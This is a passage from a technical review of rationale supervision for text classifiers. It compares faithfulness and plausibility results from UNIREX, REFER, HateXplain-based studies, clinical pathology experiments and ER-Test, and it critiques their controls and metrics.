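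Training an extractor on human highlights without the faithfulness losses (the row for the plausibility loss) gave almost the same faithfulness scores as Integrated Gradients on an ordinary classifier. The gains in faithfulness came from the faithfulness losses. With all the losses, the extractor with a separate network had an AUPRC of 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 93.8%. Its AUPRC was still about 0.75 when only 0.5% of the training texts had highlights, because the researchers repeated those texts often enough to include some in every batch.

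In a user study, five people saw highlights for 50 SST sentences and guessed what each model had predicted. They guessed correctly 84% of the time with UNIREX and 41% with a select-then-predict model that had also learned from human highlights. The select-then-predict model had good token F1 and AUPRC scores, but it often predicted the wrong label while highlighting the evidence for the correct label.

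### Letting the extractor learn from the classifier

In REFER, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini keep the three kinds of loss but also train the extractor on the faithfulness losses. To do this, they estimate a gradient for the step that selects the top tokens. Let s be the token scores, r(s) the resulting selection, g the gradient of the loss with respect to that selection, and ε random noise. The estimate is

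r(s + ε) − r(s − λg + ε)

Suppose the scores of four tokens are 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, and the extractor selects two. If g is 0.3 for the second token, −0.2 for the third and 0 for the others, including the second token increases the loss and including the third would reduce it. With λ = 1 and no noise, subtracting λg gives adjusted scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.1, which select the first and third tokens. The original selection minus the adjusted one is (0, 1, −1, 0), so a training step lowers the second token's score and raises the third's. The paper prints a plus sign before λg, probably by mistake, since adding λg would move the scores in the wrong direction. REFER chooses λ automatically.

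These are the results on e-SNLI, with the scores for the first two rows taken from the UNIREX study:

| Method | Macro F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, Integrated Gradients | 90.8 | 0.379 | 0.478 | 0.308 | 0.414 |
| UNIREX, shared layers | 90.6 | 0.772 | 0.876 | 0.353 | 0.356 |
| REFER | 91.1 | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.309 | 0.040 |

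REFER's sufficiency is much better than UNIREX's, but its comprehensiveness is no better than Integrated Gradients' on an ordinary classifier. On CoS-E, REFER's comprehensiveness was 0.121, compared with 0.216 for Integrated Gradients and 0.390 for UNIREX.

Both papers summarise their results with a composite score, which rescales each metric so that the worst method in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1, then averages faithfulness, plausibility and task performance. A method's composite score can therefore change when someone adds another method to the comparison, and the average can hide a poor result on one metric. REFER scores 0.957 on e-SNLI, against 0.838 for UNIREX. Its abstract also reports a 3% gain on CoS-E, but in the detailed results it scores slightly lower than UNIREX on that dataset, at 0.808 against 0.813.

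REFER's highlights also stayed close to the human ones when its predictions were wrong. Token F1 was 0.80 for correct predictions and 0.70 for incorrect ones, while sufficiency worsened from 0.05 to 0.16. The annotators had marked evidence for the correct label, so highlights this close to theirs probably do not explain why the model predicted a different one. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini likewise conclude that the model does not rely strongly on the highlighted words when it makes a mistake.

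They also tested whether learning from highlights helps on unfamiliar data. HANS is a set of sentence pairs designed to fool classifiers that rely on shortcuts such as shared words. Training with the faithfulness and plausibility losses improved sufficiency on HANS from 0.305 to 0.071, but accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.1%. On MNLI, a more varied set of sentence pairs, sufficiency improved from 0.206 to 0.109 and accuracy fell from 74.7% to 74.1%. The accuracy results give no evidence that training made the classifier rely less on shortcuts.

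## Checking what rationale supervision really changed

Training a classifier to reproduce human highlights teaches part of it to pick out the highlighted words. Its token F1 and AUPRC against human highlights should therefore rise whether or not it uses those words to choose a label. To find out what changed, an evaluator needs measurements that the training did not target.

Several different changes could accompany a rise in plausibility, and other measurements help to tell them apart:

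| What training changed | Faithfulness of the trained highlights | Another method's agreement with people | Comprehensiveness of random highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier relies more on the marked words | Better | Better | Little change |
| Only the highlights changed, and the classifier already relied on the marked words | Better | No change | No change |
| Only the highlights changed, and the classifier relies on other words | Worse | No change | No change |
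| The classifier loses confidence whenever words are missing | Higher comprehensiveness | No change | Higher |

Rationale supervision can improve the highlights without improving the classifier, and this is easy to overlook. For example, a hate speech classifier probably relies on slurs even without annotators' rationales. If an attention head learns to highlight slurs, it will explain the classifier more accurately but leave it no better at classifying.

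An evaluator can separate these cases with five checks:

1. Measure comprehensiveness and sufficiency with and without supervision, and normalize them, because the scores come from two different classifiers.
2. Score the highlights of an attribution method that the training loss did not target, such as LIME if the loss acted on attention.
3. Score random highlights on both classifiers, and train another classifier on random words in place of the human ones.
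4. Compare accuracy with that of a classifier trained for equally long without human highlights.
5. Repeat the accuracy test on data from another source.

The most direct test is to remove the words that people marked, rather than the classifier's own highlights, and measure how far the classifier's confidence falls, then do the same with an equal number of random words from the same text. If the difference between the two falls is larger with supervision than without it, the classifier has probably come to depend more on the marked words.

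### Highlights that training did not target

Published results on HateXplain already allow part of this comparison. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* reprints scores for two networks with and without the HateXplain loss. The loss targets attention, but the scores also cover highlights from LIME, which it does not target:

| Classifier | Highlights | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
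|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | Attention | 0.643 | 0.278 | −0.001 |
| Recurrent network | LIME | 0.650 | 0.308 | −0.075 |
| Recurrent network, HateXplain loss | Attention | 0.841 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| Recurrent network, HateXplain loss | LIME | 0.685 | 0.343 | −0.075 |
| BERT | Attention | 0.778 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.747 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| BERT, HateXplain loss | Attention | 0.626 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
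| BERT, HateXplain loss | LIME | 0.722 | 0.500 | 0.004 |

The loss raised the AUPRC of the recurrent network's attention by 0.198 but LIME's by only 0.035. LIME is noisy and would probably miss part of a real change, but the size of the gap suggests most of the improvement was confined to the attention weights.

We can also use these scores to compare attention with LIME on one classifier at a time, which tests faithfulness in a way that depends less on normalization. The recurrent network's attention was worse than LIME by 0.030 on comprehensiveness and 0.074 on sufficiency without the loss, and by 0.062 and 0.114 with it. On comprehensiveness, BERT's attention was slightly better than LIME without the loss and 0.076 worse with it. LIME's usual advantage on these metrics cannot explain these changes, because it was also present without the loss. After supervision, the recurrent network's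 attention agreed much better with people but was a worse explanation of the classifier, relative to LIME, than before.

The classifier's predictions provide another check. Eilertsen and colleagues report three bias scores, which measure how well a classifier separates toxic posts from normal ones when some of the posts mention an identity group. On HateXplain, they increased the weight of their attention loss from 0 to 100. The correlation between the trained head's attention and the human marks rose from −0.08 to 0.65, but each bias score ended within 0.004 of its value without the loss. They credit supervision for a score of 0.835 on one of these measures, compared with 0.757 for the published BERT classifier. But their own BERT classifier scored 0.817 without supervision, so most of that difference must have another cause.

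These results are consistent with the suspicion that the classifier relies little on the supervised head. Someone with access to the model could test this by giving every token equal weight in that head and counting how many predictions change.

### Varying the training target

Muscato and colleagues trained classifiers to match either the majority, union or graded version of the human highlights, or a random sample of words. They used two training methods, supervised attention and masked rationale prediction, on BERT for HateXplain and on BERTimbau, a Portuguese version of BERT, for HateBRXplain. They combined the graded highlights with graded labels, such as 67% hate speech and 33% offensive.

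They also define a target that marks every word, which would have been a useful control, but their main results leave it out. For the graded targets they tried several losses, and they report the best configurations. The highlights always come from attention. These are the results for supervised attention:

| Dataset and target | Macro F1 | IOU-F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
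|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain, majority | 0.682 | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.417 | −0.013 |
| HateXplain, union | 0.662 | 0.484 | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.428 | −0.031 |
| HateXplain, random | 0.659 | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.681 | 0.380 | −0.010 |
| HateXplain, graded (cross-entropy) | 0.678 | 0.372 | 0.474 | 0.725 | 0.332 | 0.012 |
| HateXplain, graded (KL divergence) | 0.673 | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.406 | −0.033 |
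| HateBRXplain, majority | 0.906 | 0.716 | 0.745 | 0.831 | 0.454 | −0.036 |
| HateBRXplain, union | 0.897 | 0.321 | 0.556 | 0.763 | 0.259 | 0.080 |
| HateBRXplain, random | 0.904 | 0.373 | 0.535 | 0.694 | 0.268 | 0.073 |
| HateBRXplain, graded (cross-entropy) | 0.896 | 0.105 | 0.322 | 0.663 | 0.142 | 0.289 |
| HateBRXplain, graded (KL divergence) | 0.909 | 0.429 | 0.655 | 0.814 | 0.388 | 0.040 |

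On HateXplain, supervised attention with the majority target has a far higher IOU-F1 than BERT with the older HateXplain loss (0.539 against 0.120). Its comprehensiveness is about the same, and its sufficiency is much better. On these numbers, the highlights became far more plausible and no less faithful.

Other results from Muscato and colleagues strengthen the suspicion that part of the difference in IOU-F1 comes from how each study calculated it. Masked rationale prediction had a published IOU-F1 of 0.141. When they ran the same method with the union target, its IOU-F1 was 0.495, while token F1 rose only from 0.504 to 0.534 and AUPRC fell from 0.745 to 0.239. A change of target is unlikely to more than triple one plausibility score while cutting another by two-thirds.

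The older loss is also a poor baseline for faithfulness because it made BERT's sufficiency worse. Compared with BERT trained on labels alone, supervised attention improved sufficiency by 0.070 and lowered comprehensiveness by 0.030. Both differences are between raw scores from different classifiers, and nobody has reported normalized scores. Masked rationale prediction did better on the soft metrics. It scored 0.652 on soft comprehensiveness and 0.145 on soft sufficiency, compared with 0.442 and 0.283 for supervised attention, although the scale of the attention weights may have affected both metrics.

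The classifier trained on random words had the highest IOU-F1 on HateXplain, 0.557. If those words were sampled from the whole post, this result would suggest that human highlights are not the reason a classifier trained on them matches people. But Muscato and colleagues define the random target only as "tokens randomly sampled", without saying whether they sampled from the whole post or only from the words that annotators had marked.

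The random variant's stated purpose was to capture variation between annotators, which suggests that its targets were sampled from the words annotators marked rather than from the whole post. A rough calculation supports this. Annotators highlighted about 5.5 of the 23.4 tokens in an average HateXplain post, so a rationale that covers the whole post has a token F1 of about 0.38, and a random rationale as long as the human one has about 0.24. The random variant scored 0.635. Targets sampled from the whole post would contain no information about which words people mark, so they could hardly have taught the classifier to reach that score.

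This argument assumes that they scored every variant against the majority reference, but they do not say so. If they scored the random variant against random words, a high score could be trivial. For example, when the reference is a random half of each post, highlighting the whole post gives a token F1 of 0.67. Either way, the random variant cannot serve as the missing control. A proper control would sample words from the whole post, match the number of human-marked words, and be scored against the ordinary human reference.

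The random variant also led only on IOU-F1. It had lower token F1, AUPRC, comprehensiveness and macro F1 than the majority version, and on HateBRXplain even its IOU-F1 was lower, at 0.373 against 0.716. The union target did even worse there, which is odd. HateBRXplain has two annotators, so the majority and union targets are identical if the majority target includes every word with at least half of the votes. If it requires both votes, the targets differ, and a classifier that learned the union would lose points for highlighting words that only one annotator marked.

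The results for the majority target may also come from a different experiment than the others. Its explanation scores match those in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* to three decimal places on both datasets, so Muscato and colleagues probably reused them. Those scores are averages over five random seeds, while the other variants used one fixed seed. Variation between seeds would not by itself explain the fall in IOU-F1 on HateBRXplain, since its standard deviation over the five seeds was only 0.025. The standard deviation for comprehensiveness was 0.114, so the difference between 0.454 and 0.268 is much less certain.

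Muscato and colleagues conclude that graded and intermediate targets score better on both ordinary and soft metrics. Their HateBRXplain results for supervised attention do not support this, because the majority target scored best on all three plausibility metrics and on ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

The same results show a link between plausibility and faithfulness. On HateBRXplain, the variants with higher token F1 generally had better comprehensiveness and sufficiency, while macro F1 stayed between 0.896 and 0.909. We would expect this if all five classifiers relied on similar offensive words and differed mainly in how accurately the supervised attention highlighted them. In that case, supervision improved some highlights without changing what the classifier relied on. Running LIME on all five would test this, since its highlights should then be nearly the same.

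In a study by Muscato and colleagues, five people rated 40 highlights for both plausibility and faithfulness. To rate faithfulness, they considered whether the prediction would change without the highlighted words. For one post, four of the five gave the maximum faithfulness rating. These ratings measure only what people expect the classifier to do.

The evidence on faithfulness is mixed. The HateXplain loss made attention a worse explanation relative to LIME, while supervising a single attention head seems to have improved sufficiency and left comprehensiveness roughly unchanged. None of these results shows that a classifier came to rely more on the marked words.

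### Differences between demographic groups

A model's highlights can match people's highlights more closely on posts about one demographic group than on posts about another. In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) tried to reduce this gap on HateXplain. They calculated the average AUPRC for posts about each of eight groups and defined the gap as the highest average minus the lowest.

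They trained a separate output of the network to predict the human marks, but scored highlights from Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which were not training targets. This avoids the most obvious circularity. If those highlights agree better with the human marks after training, the classifier itself has probably changed.

However, their main comparison cannot isolate the effect of human highlights. BERT and RoBERTa were trained on labels alone for 10 epochs (passes through the training data). The full model was RoBERTa trained for up to 20 epochs with human highlights and an adversary, a second network that predicts which group a post is about. The classifier learns internal representations that make this prediction harder. On the test posts, AUPRC with Integrated Gradients was 0.51 for BERT, 0.55 for RoBERTa and 0.58 for the full model.

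The full model's scores were also more even across groups:

| Group | BERT, Integrated Gradients | RoBERTa, Integrated Gradients | Full model, Integrated Gradients | BERT, SHAP | Full model, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Arab people | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Gay people | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| White people | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
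| Muslims | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Jewish people | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Black people | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Refugees | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

With Integrated Gradients, the gap in this table falls from 0.11 for BERT to 0.05 for RoBERTa and 0.03 for the full model. Talukdar and colleagues report 0.08 for BERT elsewhere, so they may have used different posts. More than half of the reduction came from replacing BERT with RoBERTa, which involved no human highlights. The SHAP scores cover only about 1,000 posts, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant for any of the three models.

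A second experiment separated the components:

| RoBERTa trained on | Macro F1 | AUPRC, Integrated Gradients | AUPRC, SHAP | Gap, Integrated Gradients | Gap, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.724 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.058 | 0.049 |
| Labels and human highlights | 0.732 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.052 | 0.043 |
| Labels, with the adversary | 0.735 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.036 | 0.028 |
| All three | 0.739 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.030 | 0.020 |

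The human highlights raised AUPRC by 0.03 with both attribution methods, while most of the narrowing of the gap came from the adversary. But for the same combination of labels and highlights, another table in the paper gives an AUPRC of 0.55 with Integrated Gradients and 0.48 with SHAP, almost the same as with labels alone. The 0.03 increase is not good evidence that supervision changed the classifier, because with one random seed it is no larger than the difference between two runs of the same set-up.

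Talukdar and colleagues report no comprehensiveness or sufficiency scores, and they warn that plausibility is not faithfulness. Equal plausibility across groups could even be misleading, because if a classifier relied on the name of one group but on insults for the others, its highlights should be less plausible for that group.

The evidence that rationale supervision improves plausibility is strong only for the highlights it trains directly. Developers can train an attention head or a separate output to closely match the highlights people choose, and the improvement carries over to new posts from the same dataset. For highlights from other attribution methods, the gains so far are small and uncertain.

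### Accuracy on the same kind of text

Human highlights take time to collect, so a developer should compare them with other uses of the annotators' time. *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for cancer pathology reports. The classifier had to identify which of 69 body parts the cancer started in. Specialists had highlighted the evidence in reports for which they disagreed with an automatic system's first choice, so these reports were probably harder than average. The highlights averaged 14 words and covered about 4% of each report.

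Metzner and colleagues did not train attention to match the highlights in their main experiments. They added each highlight to the training data as a short text of its own, with the report's label. As a control, they added the same number of new labelled reports instead. They tested Clinical-Longformer, a model for long medical texts, on its own and with an extra attention mechanism for phrases:

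| Training data | Accuracy, standard | Macro F1, standard | Accuracy, phrase attention | Macro F1, phrase attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87,252 reports | 0.885 | 0.567 | 0.900 | 0.597 |
| Plus all 96,679 highlights | 0.888 | 0.571 | 0.904 | 0.617 |
| Plus highlights with sufficiency below 0.8 | 0.890 | 0.586 | 0.904 | 0.620 |
| Plus highlights with sufficiency below 0.183 | 0.888 | 0.580 | 0.904 | 0.610 |
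| Plus 96,679 more reports | 0.903 | 0.611 | 0.908 | 0.625 |

The highlights helped a little, but the extra reports helped more in every column. When Metzner and colleagues instead added up to 1,000 highlights for each of ten common cancer sites, overall performance usually fell slightly. In a preliminary test closer to the usual form of rationale supervision, the model also had to predict which tokens were marked. Accuracy stayed at 0.881, but macro F1 fell from 0.547 to 0.525.

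Metzner and colleagues recommend labelling more reports if accuracy is the goal. However, the control matched the number of training examples without matching the annotation effort. A full report contains about 40 times as many words as a highlight, but someone who has already read a report to label it can highlight the evidence quickly. They acknowledge that collecting labels and highlights together gives the most benefit for the effort.

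The extra reports also improved the explanations. Metzner and colleagues measured how many of the human-marked words in 2,446 test reports were among the words with the highest attention. Agreement was highest for the model trained on reports and highlights. But at the level of single words, the model trained on extra reports instead of highlights did about as well. Without this control, researchers would have credited the highlights with the whole improvement.

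Another of their experiments may explain why the highlights added so little. Models trained on reports with the highlighted words deleted were almost as accurate as those trained on complete reports (0.881 against 0.885 for the standard version, and 0.900 for both with phrase attention). Models trained only on the highlights reached 0.801 and 0.780. The reports evidently contain enough other evidence for a classifier to do well without the words that specialists chose.

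Sufficiency did not reliably identify the most useful highlights. The looser cut-off, 0.8, gave the best macro F1 of the three versions with highlights, but by only 0.003 with phrase attention. The stricter cut-off, 0.183, should have left better highlights but gave worse results than the looser one on both models. One possible reason is that a highlight scores well when the existing classifier can already predict the class from it, so training on that highlight helps least. The score also depends on how common the class is. Metzner and colleagues found better sufficiency for frequent cancer sites and suspect that the model was more confident about them.

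Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, examine in more detail which rationales help. On MultiRC, an ordinary BERT classifier was right 68% of the time with the full text and 74% with only the human rationale. This advantage lasted until they had removed about 40% of the rationale's tokens, while adding an equal number of irrelevant tokens did much less harm. Missing evidence therefore matters more than extra words, but the usual loss penalises both errors equally. On FEVER and e-SNLI, the classifier needed more than 90% of the rationale.

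The remaining 26% of MultiRC rationales led the classifier to a wrong answer. Given the full text, it would have answered 27% of those questions correctly. Human rationales therefore turned a right answer into a wrong one for about 7% of all questions, and a model trained to imitate every rationale is also trained to imitate these.

Carton and colleagues changed the training of a select-then-predict model in four ways:

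- They gave more weight to finding the marked tokens than to avoiding unmarked ones.
- They made the model select whole sentences.
- They left unselected words visible to the predictor and added a signal to show which words were important.
- They ignored human rationales that did not help the classifier reach the correct label.

Their methods improved accuracy by 3% on MultiRC but only 0.4% on e-SNLI, and they also improved agreement with the human rationales. When the unselected words stay visible, however, the predictor can use the whole text and no longer has to rely on the selected words. Its highlights then need the same faithfulness tests as any other model's.

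Carton and colleagues kept rationales that led to the correct label, while Metzner and colleagues kept those that preserved the classifier's confidence in its own prediction, even if it was wrong. This difference may explain why Carton and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the failure of Metzner and colleagues' filter. The difference in tasks may also matter. Showing a model where to look can help a great deal on MultiRC, where each question depends on a few particular sentences, but the pathology reports contained enough evidence outside the rationales.

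Human highlights sometimes improve accuracy by up to a few points on text from the same source as the training data. They help most when the evidence is hard to find and the highlights contain nearly all of it.

### Data from another source

A classifier can be accurate on familiar data because it has learned a shortcut that fails elsewhere. Human highlights might discourage such shortcuts, and an ordinary test set would not reveal the benefit. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-Test*, looked for it with three kinds of test:

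1. **Unseen datasets:** the classifier does the same task on data from a different collection.
2. **Contrast sets:** people edit test examples to change their meaning, for example from "big dog" to "small dog". The classifier gets credit only if it is right about the original and every edited version.
3. **Functional tests:** examples built from templates check one ability at a time, such as handling negation or typing errors.

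One study tested losses that push a model's attribution scores towards the words people highlight as rationales, using two tasks and six datasets. The losses had little effect on data similar to the training data but sometimes produced large gains on data that differed from it. The best loss depended on the task. The losses could help even when only a few training texts had highlights, or when the highlights came from a general list of relevant words instead of from people reading the texts.

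These gains are better evidence that the classifier changed than any plausibility score is, because changing only the highlights cannot affect a prediction. But they do not show that the classifier adopted the annotators' reasons. An extra loss can prevent overfitting even if the classifier does not adopt those reasons, so a classifier trained on random highlights is the right comparison here too.

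Joshi and colleagues also found that an hour of highlighting improved performance on other data more than an hour of labelling did. This does not necessarily conflict with Metzner and colleagues' advice to label more reports, because they tested their models on reports from the same cancer registries that supplied the training data. A developer whose classifier will be used on unfamiliar text may therefore have good reason to collect highlights, even if they do not improve the ordinary test score.

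The benefit is not guaranteed, since REFER became slightly less accurate on both of its unfamiliar datasets even as its sufficiency improved. But its training also used faithfulness losses, so the human highlights may not have caused these changes.
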